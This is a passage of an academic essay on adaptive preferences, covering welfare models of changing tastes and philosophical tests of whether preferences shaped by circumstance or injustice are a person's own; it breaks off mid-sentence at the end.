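A man living on a farm is lonely and wants to move to the town. Once he is used to company, he wants the excitement of the city. After some years of noise, he longs for the farm. He approves of each move when he makes it, and after three moves he is back where he began. Albert and Hahnel quote a similar example from Elster's *Logic and Society*, in which a walker can get from any point to any other without ever going uphill because the contours of the land change along the way.

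### Comparing satisfaction across tastes

One response is to compare how much satisfaction Pavel gets under each set of tastes, an approach associated with Harsanyi's *Welfare economics of variable tastes* (1953). Life on the farm rates 7 with a farmer's tastes, and life in the town rates 6 with a townsman's tastes. If the ratings measure the same thing in both rows, the farm is better for him.

People often make rough comparisons of this kind, as when a grandmother decides that she enjoys gardening more now than she enjoyed dancing at twenty. But Pavel may have changed how he uses the scale. Now that he has seen the city's theatres, he might rate a farm evening 5 instead of 7, even if he would enjoy it as much as before. To correct for this, we would need evidence about his satisfaction other than his own ratings.

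Even if we measured satisfaction perfectly, Sen's objection would remain that people resigned to hardship may be satisfied with very little. Pavel rated his life 6 with the well and 5 with the tap, so by this method the tap made him worse off, although he preferred the tap both before and after he got it.

### Von Weizsäcker's improvement paths

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker tried to do without such comparisons. In 1971 he published a model with two goods, in which people's tastes depended on what they had consumed in the previous period. According to Albert and Hahnel, the economists Ahmad El-Safty and Robert Pollak later showed that his approach works only in a narrow class of cases. In 2005 von Weizsäcker asked what restrictions on changing tastes would allow his approach to work for any number of goods.

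His answer uses a formal definition of adaptive preferences. Let x and y be two baskets of goods, and let q(x) stand for the tastes a person has after living with x for a long time. Her preferences are adaptive if, for any two baskets,

y ≻ x under q(x) implies y ≻ x under q(y),

where ≻ means "is preferred to". If she would give up x for y while she is used to x, she will still rank y above x once she is used to y. Living with something never makes her think less of it than she did from a distance. This differs from the sense of "adaptive preference" in the rest of the debate, because it concerns what a person has and not what she could have had. A girl who grows fond of her goats out of habit, with a school across the road, fits the definition as well as one who has no school.

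Tastes take time to adjust. Von Weizsäcker represents them by q, a fading record of past consumption, which changes according to

dq/dt = Qx − αq.

Current consumption x adds to the record q in proportions given by Q, and the record fades at the rate α. If x stays constant, q settles at Qx/α. The person's utility at any moment is U(x; q), and von Weizsäcker refuses to compare its values across different tastes.

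He asks only whether her consumption at each moment is at least as good, by her tastes at that moment, as it was just before. If it always is, and she finishes with a definite improvement, she has followed an improving path. He then assumes, in what he calls the Improvement Axiom, that a person whose tastes have adapted to her starting point prefers an improving path to staying put, even if she knows her tastes will change on the way.

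Circles like Pavel's remain a problem, so von Weizsäcker requires that no improving path return to its starting point. He proves that, under this condition and four others, a function V ranks all the baskets, with V(y) greater than V(x) exactly when an improving path leads from x to y. The other conditions include that people always want more of everything and that small changes don't abruptly reverse their preferences.

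This method can sometimes decide between the farm and the town. Suppose Pavel would refuse to move straight from his farm to the centre of town, but would gladly move to a cottage at the edge of town and, after a few years there, gladly move to the centre. If no series of moves he would gladly make leads back to the farm, the town ranks above the farm.

The definition of adaptive preferences does not by itself rule out circles. Pavel's preferences among the farm, the town and the city satisfy it, yet they form a circle. He prefers the town to the farm both before and after moving there, and the same holds for his moves from the town to the city and from the city back to the farm. *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker 2013) shows that adaptive preferences exclude circles if they also meet conditions of continuity, non-satiation and regularity. These conditions suit quantities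 of bread and cloth better than three separate ways of life. Von Weizsäcker observed in 2005 that he could not simply extend his theorem to goods that come only in whole numbers.

Von Weizsäcker also describes "anti-adaptive" people, who think less of whatever they have. Such a person could move back and forth between two flats forever and feel that every move was an improvement. He thinks people are generally not like this, and the experiments in which people come to like what they chose give his view some support. But the experiments on reactance show that people sometimes want an option more after losing it, so his condition won't always hold.

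The Improvement Axiom is harder to accept than it first appears. A man whose income stays the same might spend slightly more of it on heroin each month because his desire for it keeps growing. Von Weizsäcker counts changes in consumption within a constant budget as improvements, which would include these. The man would approve of each month's choice when he made it, but if he could foresee the whole course at the start, he would probably prefer to stay as he was.

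### Elster and the Industrial Revolution

Von Weizsäcker thinks his adaptive preferences are closely related to Elster's, but he relies on the feature Elster criticizes. His function V gives weight to a person's attachment to what she has, however she became attached to it. If her landlord wants the farm, he can offer her Pavel's cottage first and the town later, and V will rise both times. Elster saw this danger in preferences that depend on past choices, calling them "a tool for self-education and manipulation alike" in a passage that Albert and Hahnel quote.

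In the preface to *Sour grapes*, Holton points out that if preferences were infinitely adaptive, they would be satisfied whatever we did. Von Weizsäcker's theory avoids this result by assuming that people always want more of everything. But that assumption excludes the people who worry Elster most, such as the widow who has stopped wanting more of anything.

Elster's own test case for such welfare judgements is the Industrial Revolution, when people's wants grew along with the means of satisfying them. Suppose a weaver in 1750 wants twelve things and has ten of them, while his great-grandson, also a weaver, wants thirty in 1850 and has twenty. The great-grandson has twice as much, but the share of wants that go unmet has risen from a sixth to a third. If frustration rises with that share, a utilitarian who measures satisfaction must conclude that industrialisation made things worse. Yet,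 as with Pavel's tap, both weavers would probably prefer the later life to the earlier one.

Elster's account of autonomy offers a way to resist the utilitarian's conclusion. If the first weaver wanted only twelve things because he could not imagine getting more, his contentment is a poor standard for judging the factory age, and some of his great-grandson's frustration comes from no longer being resigned. But more frustration isn't always a sign of more autonomy. The great-grandson has not been freed from anything if ten of his new wants are for gin, or for things he wants only because his neighbours have them.

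Von Weizsäcker also extends his theory to people who influence one another's tastes, but he acknowledges that the Improvement Axiom then includes a "no envy assumption". Each person has to prefer improvement to standing still even if others improve much more. A weaver whose wages rise by a tenth while the mill owner builds a mansion might not have that preference.

### Preferences about preferences, and opportunities

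Another way to choose between Pavel's farm tastes and his town tastes is to ask which he would rather have. The economist David George took this approach in *Preference Pollution* (2001), arguing that markets often give people preferences they would prefer not to have. A man who eats crisps every evening and wishes he didn't like them has a complaint against the manufacturer, even though he gets what he wants. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* proposes collecting data on such second-order preferences and using them to refine the welfare rankings that economists draw from people's choices.

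Appealing to second-order preferences helps when they stay the same while first-order preferences change. The crisp-eater, for example, wishes for other tastes both before and after supper. But moving to town may also change what kind of person Pavel wants to be, and then his second-order preferences before and after the move disagree too.

A broader version of the idea favors the preference that best fits everything else the person cares about. If someone chooses cake at lunch but regrets it and is training for a marathon, his preference for fruit fits better with his other attitudes. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) accepts that this can work for small interventions, such as rearranging a cafeteria, but argues that large ones change the other attitudes as well. A climate policy that leads people to eat less meat over thirty years may also change what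 they think of cooking, animals and Sunday lunch. The article recommends treating preferences as imprecise evidence of welfare that can narrow the range of answers, and combining them with other kinds of evidence.

The economist Robert Sugden would give up preference satisfaction as the standard. He proposes judging institutions by how much opportunity they give people to get whatever they might want, without asking whether those wants are stable or consistent. *Preferences versus opportunities* (2022) reports that several critics of welfare economics have taken this view in recent years. If Pavel can live on the farm or in the town, he has more opportunity than if he is confined to one of them, whatever his tastes become.

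Sugden's proposal resembles the capability approach in valuing what people are able to do, but it needs no list of the opportunities that matter most. However, it often gives no ranking. If the government can provide either a road to the farm or a flat in the town, the proposal can't rank them, because each offers an opportunity that the other doesn't. The circle of farm, town and city raises a different doubt. If every move costs Pavel 100 euros, one round leaves him 300 euros poorer in the place where he started. He could have stopped at any point, so a theorist who cares only about opportunity has little reason to object, but most people would think something had gone wrong.

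### Choosing an outlook

In all these accounts, tastes change as a by-product of how people live. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, suppose instead that people at least partly choose their preferences. A person adopts a worldview, which shapes how she judges her experiences, and she leans towards worldviews that will make her expected circumstances more satisfying. How strongly she does so depends on her mindset flexibility, which determines how much weight she gives her anticipated worldview relative to her current one.

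For someone who expects to keep whatever worldview she adopts next, the choice comes down to finding the worldview a′ that maximises

(1 − λ) U(a′, x′) + λ U(a, x′).

Here a is her current worldview, x′ is the action she would take if she adopted the worldview a′, and U is the utility of an action according to a worldview. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on her current worldview, so a low λ means a flexible mindset. The first term measures how good her new life will seem once she has changed, and the second measures how good it seems to her now.

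Take Ana, the violinist whom eleven orchestras rejected. Suppose that as a performer she rates continuing to audition at 6 and teaching at 2, and that as a teacher she would rate auditioning at 3 and teaching at 9. If she remains a performer, both terms use the same worldview and the total is 6. If she becomes a teacher, the total is

(1 − λ) × 9 + λ × 2 = 9 − 7λ.

This is greater than 6 when λ is below about 0.43. If λ is 0.2, she gets 7.6 from changing her outlook, so she changes it. If λ is 0.8, she would get only 3.4, so she keeps auditioning.

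If Ana can never join an orchestra and can only teach, the second term is 2λ whatever outlook she adopts. Only the first term then depends on her outlook, so even if she is only slightly flexible, she will come to see herself as a teacher. This is a model of sour grapes, but the equation describes only which outlook she ends up with. It fits equally well whether she adapts unconsciously, like the fox, or deliberately plans her character.

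Circles like Pavel's cannot arise among the pure worldviews in this model, even if people don't foresee that they will change again. Bernheim and colleagues prove this by ranking each action by its utility according to the worldview that values it most. A person switches only if the switch moves her up this ranking, as when Ana goes from 6 to 9, so she can never return to where she began. Pavel's preferences always favour a place other than the one where he lives, whereas a person in the model who adopts a worldview also takes the action it recommends.

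The proof depends on comparing Ana's 6 as a performer with her 9 as a teacher, which is the comparison across tastes that von Weizsäcker refused to make. The model assumes that Ana can make it. This may be reasonable for predicting what she will do, and AI researchers have used the model this way to simulate users. But a government that wants to close its orchestras cannot decide whether to do so just by predicting that flexible musicians will soon be happy as teachers. It still has to decide how much weight to give the 2 that Ana assigns to teaching while she is a performer.

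## Does endorsing a preference on reflection make it one's own?

Endorsing a preference does little to make it one's own if the standards behind the endorsement are as suspect as the preference. A person who gives up an ambition as an adult can usually judge the change by standards she already had, but someone who has lived in the same narrow circumstances since childhood may have acquired both her preferences and her standards from those circumstances.

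A man who eats crisps every evening but wishes he didn't like them is an easy case, because he rejects his own taste. Cases are harder when people approve of a preference that others blame on their circumstances. Many philosophers would settle these with a procedural test, which considers how a person relates to her preference and not what the preference is for, so a nun, a soldier and a stockbroker could all pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* gives a reason for leaving the content open: governing oneself is different from governing oneself well, and a test that recognized only sensible preferences as a person's own would give others an excuse to overrule the rest.

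### Three tests of one marriage

In 1973 the philosopher Thomas Hill described a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his career. She seldom forms interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She is happy, and proud to serve him. We can call her Helen and suppose that she grew up in a town where women could hardly earn a living and girls learned early to please men.

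Many wives defer to their husbands because they would otherwise be poor or in danger, like the woman in Baber's example who stays with a violent husband. In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Garnett sets these cases aside and considers a wife who would defer even if nothing forced her to. Suppose Helen now has savings, a job offer and friends who would take her in, and still wants to put her husband first.

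Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, builds his test on second-order desires, or desires about desires. Such a desire is a volition if the person wants a particular desire to move her to act. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but doesn't want the craving to move him to act. When he takes the drug, he can truthfully say that a force other than his own moved him. Frankfurt later added that a person must identify with her desire wholeheartedly.

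Helen passes this test easily. She wants to defer, and she wants that desire to govern what she does. She would fail if, while agreeing to the move, she wished she could stop deferring.

But suppose the hypnotist who makes someone crave raw onions also gives her a wholehearted wish to act on the craving. Under Frankfurt's test, the craving would be her own. To avoid this result, the philosopher John Christman makes authenticity depend on the preference's history. In his 2009 version, a desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting critically on how it arose. Feeling alienated means judging the desire negatively or having a negative emotional reaction to it. Christman's test is more lenient than Colburn's rule about covert influence, because a person may discover a hidden influence and not mind it.

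The onion-eater would probably be appalled to learn about the hypnotist. Helen might be angry to learn that her parents praised her, but never her brothers, for giving way. But she might equally be grateful to them, in which case she passes Christman's test. Paul Benson made a similar objection to an earlier version of the test, which counted a desire as a person's own only if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted it had she been paying attention. Benson described an eighteen-year-old student with good grades and many friends who feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair and make-up. Her belief that her worth depends on her looks is so ingrained, Benson argued, that she would not have resisted it even if she had watched herself acquiring it.

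On an informed-desire test, a preference counts if the person would keep it with full information and clear thought. This works well when the problem is ignorance, as with the villager who doesn't know that the garment factory hires women. But suppose Helen, who defers to her husband, knows what she could earn and vividly imagines both an equal marriage and a life on her own. The philosopher Susan Babbitt argues that such a wife would still choose to defer, because she sees being inferior to men as part of who she is. To change her preference, she would need a deep change in how she sees herself, which information alone would not bring about.

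Some philosophers accept that Helen is autonomous. Marilyn Friedman thinks a woman who acts on what she most deeply cares about is autonomous enough, even if she cares most about serving someone else. Friedman adds that such a woman is less autonomous than one who rejects norms of subservience altogether. Others think that if Helen passes all three tests, something must be wrong with the tests.

### Standards from the same source

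Suppose a preference is a person's own only if she endorses it by standards that are also her own. Those standards then need endorsement by further standards, and so on. The series either never ends, goes in a circle, or stops at a standard she has never endorsed. Helen, for example, wants to defer to her husband because she thinks a good wife does. She wants to be a good wife because she thinks a woman's worth lies in her family. If a friend asks why, she may say that every decent person thinks so, which is what her mother told her.

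Each further level of reflection would make a mistake less likely if the levels were independent checks, but Helen's upbringing influenced all of them. A carpenter who suspects that his ruler is too short learns nothing by comparing it with others from the same faulty batch. Christman's test has the same weakness, because how Helen feels about her upbringing depends on what it taught her to value. The informed-desire test has it too, because new information may correct her beliefs about her options without changing what she counts as a reason for choosing one of them.

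Reflection can favour the less authentic part of a person. Suppose Helen gets angry when her husband accepts a job in another city without asking her, and then reproaches herself for being angry. By Frankfurt's test, the anger is alien to her and the reproach is her own. Yet the anger may be the best sign of what she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that second-order judgements like her reproach are often rationalizations or self-deception.

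Holding a standard that sounds independent is not enough either. Martin (2024), in *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy*, discusses a university student who performed in violent, degrading pornography and said it made her feel strong and independent. She valued independence, which is the opposite of Helen's ideal, but Martin argues that her culture had influenced her understanding of independence. Martin also gives a milder example from the philosophers Joel Anderson and Axel Honneth. A man will find it hard to value being a stay-at-home father if everyone around him uses the phrase as a euphemism for unemployment.

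### Where reflection can stop

Frankfurt replies that the series of endorsements ends when a person identifies decisively with one of her desires, because by committing to it she settles all the higher-order questions at once. This explains why Helen doesn't have to spend her life reflecting, but not why the point where she stops is her own. She may be decisive because she learned not to question her husband.

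Another reply puts conditions on the reflection. Diana Meyers thinks an autonomous person needs certain skills, including introspection and imagination, which a restrictive upbringing can damage. She describes education programmes about female genital cutting that encouraged women to explore their feelings about their sexuality and to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but not their culture. If Helen has never been able to imagine a marriage in which she has a say, her approval of her marriage means less.

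Conditions of this kind stop the regress, because a person can have an imagination without endorsing it. But it is hard to decide which influences damage reflection. If being brought up to believe that wives should defer counts as one, the test is no longer neutral about the content of Helen's preferences. If it doesn't count, Helen may satisfy every condition and still defer.

Westlund proposes that an autonomous person must be prepared to answer for her commitments when others challenge them. Suppose Helen can only repeat that her husband's wishes matter more. Her neighbour, who defers just as much, cites the Bible, listens to objections and explains why they don't convince her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology* (2009), Westlund would count only someone like the neighbour as autonomous. The requirement distinguishes a considered commitment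 from a reflex, and a friend could check whether each woman meets it by talking to her. But people who have thoroughly absorbed an oppressive norm often defend it with confidence, and Benson's student could probably give a very good account of why appearances matter.

The best reply to the regress is that nobody chooses her first standards. Garnett points out that a deferential wife can acquire her values through the same kind of upbringing as anyone else. A judge who learned fairness from her grandmother didn't choose to value it either. If a standard must be self-chosen to be one's own, nobody has an authentic preference, and adaptive preferences are no less authentic than others.

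This reply defeats the demand for self-made standards. But if an unchosen standard can be a person's own, then Helen's can be hers, and endorsement doesn't distinguish her case from the judge's. Garnett thinks any test based on what a person identifies with will have this problem, because human psychology is so flexible that people can identify with almost anything.

### Bruckner's defence and Superson's objection

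Bruckner argued in 2009, two years before his reply to Colburn, that many adaptive preferences are rational. His example is Veronica, a talented tennis player who hopes to compete in the Olympics. After years of practice she realizes that she will never be good enough, and comes to prefer being a local star. The change may have happened without her noticing, so Elster would not call it autonomous. Bruckner thinks it matters whether she keeps the preference autonomously, not whether she acquired it that way.

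Bruckner starts from ordinary preferences. People don't choose what causes them to like the food they grew up with, but liking it still gives them a reason to order one dish rather than another. He sees no basis for treating adaptive preferences differently, so he presumes that they give reasons too. The person's own appraisal can overturn that presumption. Veronica's preference is rational if she endorses it on reflection in response to what she can actually achieve, but not if she endorses it only because she wrongly believes that the national team has stopped recruiting.

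Bruckner concedes that he has not fully explained what kind of reflection is needed. People can endorse foolish preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, but requiring full information about every alternative would demand too much.

Veronica is a favourable case for him. She learned what makes a life worthwhile from her family, friends and schooling as well as from tennis, so she can judge her new ambition by standards that her failure did not create. The same is true of Ana, the violinist who turned to teaching after eleven rejections. It is much less true of the goat-herding girl, whose village may have taught her both to expect no schooling and to think that girls don't need any.

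Bruckner allows for such cases by adding a moral condition. An adaptive preference counts as the person's own only if her society provides certain liberties and opportunities, such as those on Nussbaum's list. This gives the right answer about the girl, but her own appraisal is no longer enough to determine which preferences are her own. Someone else has to decide what she is entitled to before anyone can rely on her endorsement.

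Informed-desire tests run into the same trouble. Superson (2005), in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests*, argues that they can require full information and freedom from psychosis and still admit what she calls deformed desires, such as a wife's wish to be servile. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on moral psychology describes three features that distinguish these desires:

- they arise in response to unjust social conditions;
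- satisfying them mainly benefits people who already have power over the person;
- they typically involve deception about what she wants or what is good for her.

Superson therefore adds a condition inspired by Kant. The person must also appreciate that she is worth as much as anyone else. Someone who does would find it irrational to adopt a desire with these features. If Helen really believed that her interests matter as much as her husband's, she would want a reason for always putting hers second.

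A defender of the original tests could answer that full information already includes the fact of equal worth. But then the tests depend on a moral claim that Helen may dispute, and they are no longer neutral about what people value. Superson's addition may also miss some of the people she is worried about. Helen's neighbour might sincerely believe that God made husbands and wives equal in worth and gave wives the duty to obey. Superson would have to show that the neighbour hasn't fully appreciated her own worth, which seems hard to do without pointing to the obedience itself.

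### Making society part of autonomy

If reflection can't expose the influence of bad circumstances, autonomy may depend directly on those circumstances. Philosophers who develop this idea call autonomy "relational", though the word covers two claims. One is that parents, teachers and friends help people develop the abilities that autonomy requires, which hardly anyone denies. The other is that certain social conditions are part of what autonomy is, so two people with identical minds can differ in how autonomous they are.

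Marina Oshana defends the more controversial claim that an autonomous person must have real power over the important matters in her life. A medieval serf lacked this power, however contented he was, because his lord controlled the routine business of his life. A newly released prisoner can have it even if he would rather go back to prison. Oshana thinks the wife in Hill's example lacks autonomy because she is subservient, not because she wants to be. Natalie Stoljar proposed in 2014 that autonomous people must be able to defy oppressive norms without suffering for it.

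These accounts avoid the regress because they don't require a person to endorse her own preferences. But they are better suited to judging her situation than her preferences. Oshana's freed prisoner doesn't become less autonomous by wanting to return to prison, so on her account we can't tell from his freedom whether that wish is authentic.

In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Khader (2020) argues that relational accounts of autonomy give perverse results in an unjust world. Because philosophers' intuitions about oppressed people's autonomy conflict, she asks how well each account serves feminists' purposes for the concept. These include describing a kind of character worth having and limiting paternalism, the overriding of people's choices for their own good.

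Khader's main example is Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour. Lydia straightens her hair, buys expensive clothes and takes care to seem agreeable, because colleagues and clients will otherwise think her hostile or incompetent. Complying helps her career, but it also reinforces what people expect of women like her. If autonomy consists in using the opportunities for success that her society offers, Lydia should comply, and so help subordinate herself. If it instead consists in living as an equal, she should act as though the penalties did not exist, and she could lose her best cases. Khader grants that some relational accounts require only that opportunities exist, but these give Lydia no guidance.

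The danger of paternalism is more serious. People usually object to coercion because it violates autonomy. If oppressed people lack autonomy by definition, this objection protects them less than it protects the people who dominate them. Suppose Lydia has come to enjoy dressing up for work, and her firm bans it to free women from the expectation. A theorist who counts opportunities as part of autonomy could conclude that the ban has made her more autonomous and overlook that she has lost something she cares about.

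Stoljar replies that her account justifies offering women opportunities, but not forcing women to use them. Khader answers that this may not prevent coercion, since banning a practice is sometimes the most effective way to free people from the expectation to take part. The philosopher Clare Chambers argues for banning breast implants on this ground. Catriona Mackenzie instead divides autonomy into several dimensions, so that someone can lack opportunities and still govern herself. Khader thinks Mackenzie then has to explain why self-government should take priority when the dimensions conflict.

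Oshana's more basic reply is that oppression itself reduces people's autonomy, and a theory merely describes this. If so, the bad effects of adopting a theory don't show that it is false. Khader believes that when several conceptions are reasonable, their practical effects are a legitimate reason for choosing between them. Even readers who disagree can accept her simpler point that we can already describe the injustice in terms of opportunity. We can say that Lydia unjustly has fewer good options than her white male colleagues without calling her less autonomous.

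Garnett offers an account of what is wrong in Helen's marriage without denying that her choice is her own. Helen treats the mere fact that her husband wants something as a weighty reason to do it, whatever it is. A patient who follows her doctor's advice doesn't do this, because she relies on the doctor's judgement about her health. A loving wife who refuses to buy her husband cigarettes doesn't do it either. Helen lets another person's will rule her, much as a robber's victim does, except that nobody is threatening her. Garnett compares her to a woman who has always dreamed of serving in the army and enlists, freely choosing a life in which others will give the orders.

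On this view, Helen can autonomously choose a life with less autonomy, and critics can find fault with that life without dismissing her choice. But the account applies only to people who submit to someone's will, and the goat-herding girl may not be obeying anyone. She wants to stay with her goats and approves of that desire, but the nearest school is still a day's walk away.

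## Can harm or injustice mark out the suspect preferences?

Harm and injustice mark out many of the preferences that people find troubling, but neither shows by itself that a preference isn't the person's own. A person may learn to endorse a preference from the same people who taught her to have it, so some philosophers also consider whether the preference harms her, what else she could have chosen, and whether anyone wronged her.

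Much of this debate concerns a woman in a very conservative society, whom we can call Meera. She gives her husband and sons more food than they need and eats so little that she becomes malnourished, although there is enough for everyone. She defends her choice as what a good wife does. Suppose also that nobody would punish her for eating more, because if her husband would beat her for it, she might just be choosing hunger over a beating.

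### Preferences that conflict with flourishing

In 2011 Serene Khader proposed a definition that drops most of Elster's conditions. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, which reviews her book of that name, she denies that adaptive preferences have to be irrational or unconscious, or that people have to form them by downgrading an option. She counts a preference as adaptive if it meets three conditions:

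- it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing;
- she formed it in conditions that were bad for basic flourishing;
- we believe others might persuade her to change it if she examined it critically and lived in better conditions.

The reasoning behind the definition is roughly this:

1. People with a fair chance in life usually want the basics of a good life, such as enough to eat.
2. When someone wants something that deprives her of these basics, bad conditions are a likely cause.
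3. She would then probably want something else if her conditions improved and she thought it over.
4. Others therefore have a reason to raise the matter with her and to improve her conditions, without assuming that she can't think for herself.

Meera's preference meets all three conditions. A violinist who gives up on orchestras and comes to love teaching doesn't have an adaptive preference in Khader's sense, because teachers can flourish. A monk who makes himself ill by fasting doesn't have one either, if he grew up in comfort and chose the monastery from many alternatives.

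Under this definition, Meera's preference can still be her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes adaptive preferences in Khader's sense as compatible with autonomy. Khader's test therefore picks out people whose preferences are bad for them, whether or not those preferences are authentic.

Whether a preference is bad for someone depends on what flourishing requires. Few people doubt that it requires food, but other requirements are more controversial. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* contrasts a celibate monk, who sees the value of sex and gives it up, with an asexual person who thinks it unimportant and lives happily without it. If everyone needs the opportunity for sexual satisfaction to flourish, the asexual person's contentment looks like a sign of an adaptive preference. The article also describes a possible circularity in Nussbaum's list of what everyone needs. People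 with reliable preferences are supposed to help draw up the list, but their preferences count as reliable only if they value what is on it.

Khader warns that outsiders may mistake a custom they find strange for a sign that the people who follow it are deprived. The philosopher Uma Narayan describes the women of the Sufi Pirzadi community in India, who live in relative seclusion at home and veil in public. The women say that seclusion severely limits their education and movement, but also that it shows modesty and gives them a higher standing than other Muslim women. An aid worker who treats the veil as the problem may only be objecting to unfamiliar clothes, but the lost schooling would be a deprivation in any community.

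The third condition requires a rather loose prediction, since others might persuade almost anybody of almost anything. There is sometimes evidence for such a prediction. In West Bengal, for example, parents' ambitions for their daughters rose after women had led the village council for two terms. But suppose Meera moves to a city, eats well for a year, hears every argument for equality and then goes back to starving herself. Her preference would no longer be adaptive by Khader's definition, although she would be as malnourished as before. Khader could accept this, because a preference can be bad for someone even if bad conditions don't sustain it.

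### Whether the person had decent options

People often complain that calling a woman's preference adaptive is disrespectful to her. Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, tries to meet this complaint by judging the options a person had and not the one she ended up preferring. Her argument can be put in four steps:

1. A person needs acceptable options to be sufficiently autonomous.
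2. Someone whose circumstances denied her such options was therefore not sufficiently autonomous, whatever she came to prefer.
3. Someone else with better options could autonomously prefer the same way of life.
4. We can therefore criticize a person's circumstances without saying that nobody could freely want to live as she does.

A doctor in Oslo might leave her job to raise five children, and a woman in a village where wives aren't allowed to work might also want nothing more than to raise her five. On Terlazzo's account, only the second woman's circumstances are at fault, so we can criticize them without telling either woman that raising children is a poor ambition.

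But somebody has to decide which options are acceptable. The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that an autonomous person needs enough options, and that they must be sufficiently varied and good. A choice of forty breakfast cereals doesn't help a woman who isn't allowed to leave the house. Explaining why it doesn't help requires some view of what matters in life, so the test isn't neutral about values, even though using it doesn't involve judging the person's own choice.

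A lack of options may also have had no effect on what someone wants. Suppose a girl in the village without a school is so fond of animals that she would have become a goatherd even with a school across the road. Her options were bad, and she has a complaint against the district. But her preference for herding goats doesn't depend on the lack of a school, so that lack is no reason to discount it.

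### Preferences that injustice has shaped

Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, requires such a causal connection and defines adaptation strictly. His example is a teenager who would most like to be a great composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She finds out she lacks the talent to compose and studies philosophy. If she has merely moved on to her second choice, she hasn't adapted. She has adapted if she would now prefer philosophy even if she could have been a great composer, and if her preference changed because composing was impossible, not because she learned something about either career.

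Enoch then argues roughly as follows:

1. An autonomous life is valuable because the person shapes it herself, in line with her deep commitments.
2. Everybody's preferences have outside causes, so having such causes doesn't make a preference any less one's own.
3. Endorsement doesn't guarantee that it is one's own, because someone like Meera may endorse her hunger without the slightest inner protest, and this seems to make her less autonomous, not more.
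4. The content of the preference isn't decisive either. A woman might go hungry for her husband out of pure love in a society where nobody expected it, and her preference could be autonomous.
5. What sets Meera's preference apart is that a social order that violated her rights shaped it. When she acts on it, the people who wronged her are indirectly shaping her life.
6. Preferences that injustice has shaped in this way are therefore less than fully autonomous, even if the person endorses them.

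Cases in which unjust treatment improves someone's preferences also support the fourth step. If someone used unjust means to make Meera want a healthy diet, nobody could object to what she wanted, but the preference would hardly be her own achievement.

An injustice in a preference's history makes the preference suspect only if its being unjust matters to how it shaped the preference, and normally only if it was done to the person herself. Enoch imagines a kidnapper who locks him for years in a room with a piano and not much else. He grows to love playing and continues after his release. Enoch thinks this preference is still his own, because the kidnapping caused it only by putting him near a piano. He admits he can't say exactly which causal connections between an injustice and a preference make the preference suspect.

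Autonomy also comes in degrees on this account. A preference is less autonomous the worse the injustice is and the larger its part, relative to other causes, in producing the preference. A person can also make the preference her own later, perhaps by understanding how injustice shaped it and endorsing it anyway. But Enoch adds that her motives for doing so must be free of the same defect, so this account may face the same regress as endorsement tests.

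The fox's change of mind passes this test, since he lost the grapes through bad luck. Enoch suggests that it would have failed if the fox had been entitled to the grapes and Aesop had taken them away because he needed a story.

The same contrast is harder to accept with people. Marta and Ilse are violinists who wanted to play in an orchestra. Marta lost the feeling in two fingers to frostbite. Ilse lived in a city where the orchestras refused to hire women. Both took up teaching, and after ten years each sincerely says she would rather teach than have the orchestral career she once wanted. On Enoch's account, Ilse's preference is less than fully autonomous, while there may be nothing wrong with Marta's. Neither preference is suspect on Khader's test, because teaching is a good life. The two preferences would probably get the same result on Terlazzo's test too, since both women lost the same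 option and kept the same others.

If you asked each woman why she prefers teaching, both would talk about their pupils, so it seems strange to say that only Marta speaks for herself. Enoch would reply that Ilse is more like a pawn in someone else's game. That gives her a grievance against the orchestras that Marta doesn't have against the weather, but it is less clear that the grievance makes her love of teaching any less her own.

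Enoch also allows that a preference caused by injustice may still be autonomous if another cause was also at work and would have been enough by itself. If frostbite had damaged Ilse's fingers in the same winter that the orchestras turned her away, her preference for teaching might count as her own. But it would be odd if a second misfortune could make her more autonomous.

The difference between the violinists matters more when other people rely on the violinists' preferences. If the would-be composer gives you her instruments because she has come to prefer philosophy, you aren't stealing them. But if she gave up music because someone lied to her about her talent, Enoch thinks her consent may count for less. Similarly, the orchestras can't defend their hiring policy by saying that Ilse is happy at her school.

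The injustice also doesn't seem to reduce what Ilse gains from teaching. Enoch doubts that a preference's history affects how much a person benefits from satisfying it, at least if preferences are simple urges. An itch gives someone a reason to scratch, whatever caused the itch. He thinks Meera's life lacks the separate value of living by commitments that are her own. On his account, a person can benefit from satisfying a preference that isn't fully her own.

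### Two counterexamples and a circle

*When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (Pettigrew 2024) argues that oppression can produce perfectly autonomous preferences. Pettigrew describes a gay man in a violently homophobic society who has always liked to solve his problems alone. The man can't stop street attacks and police intimidation by himself, so he grudgingly joins an activist group. Over time, he comes to value working with the others so much that he would choose it even if he could succeed alone. He has this preference because oppression closed off the alternative, yet Pettigrew hesitates to call it nonautonomous.

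Enoch could answer that the man had never worked closely with others, and learned that it was good when he tried it. This plausibly describes many activists, and on Enoch's definition they would not have adapted. But the answer doesn't help if the man changed his mind only because acting alone was hopeless. Enoch might then say that the oppression didn't shape the preference in the right way. Yet the man joined the group to fight the oppression, so the oppression was hardly as incidental as the kidnapping was in the piano case. Without an independent account of the right way, this reply would exempt any case that looks harmless.

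In Pettigrew's other example, a society believes that boys are innately wise and never need correcting. It gives girls plenty of freedom but scolds and punishes them when they are selfish or cruel. The boys grow up to have rotten values and the girls sound ones, because the girls come to value the restrictions placed on them. Pettigrew thinks the society treats women unjustly, but he is reluctant to say that their decent values aren't their own. Enoch has a better reply to this example, because correcting a child for cruelty doesn't wrong her. The injustice was in the belief that only girls needed correcting, which may be incidental to how each girl learned to be kind.

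Pettigrew also argues that Enoch's test may be circular:

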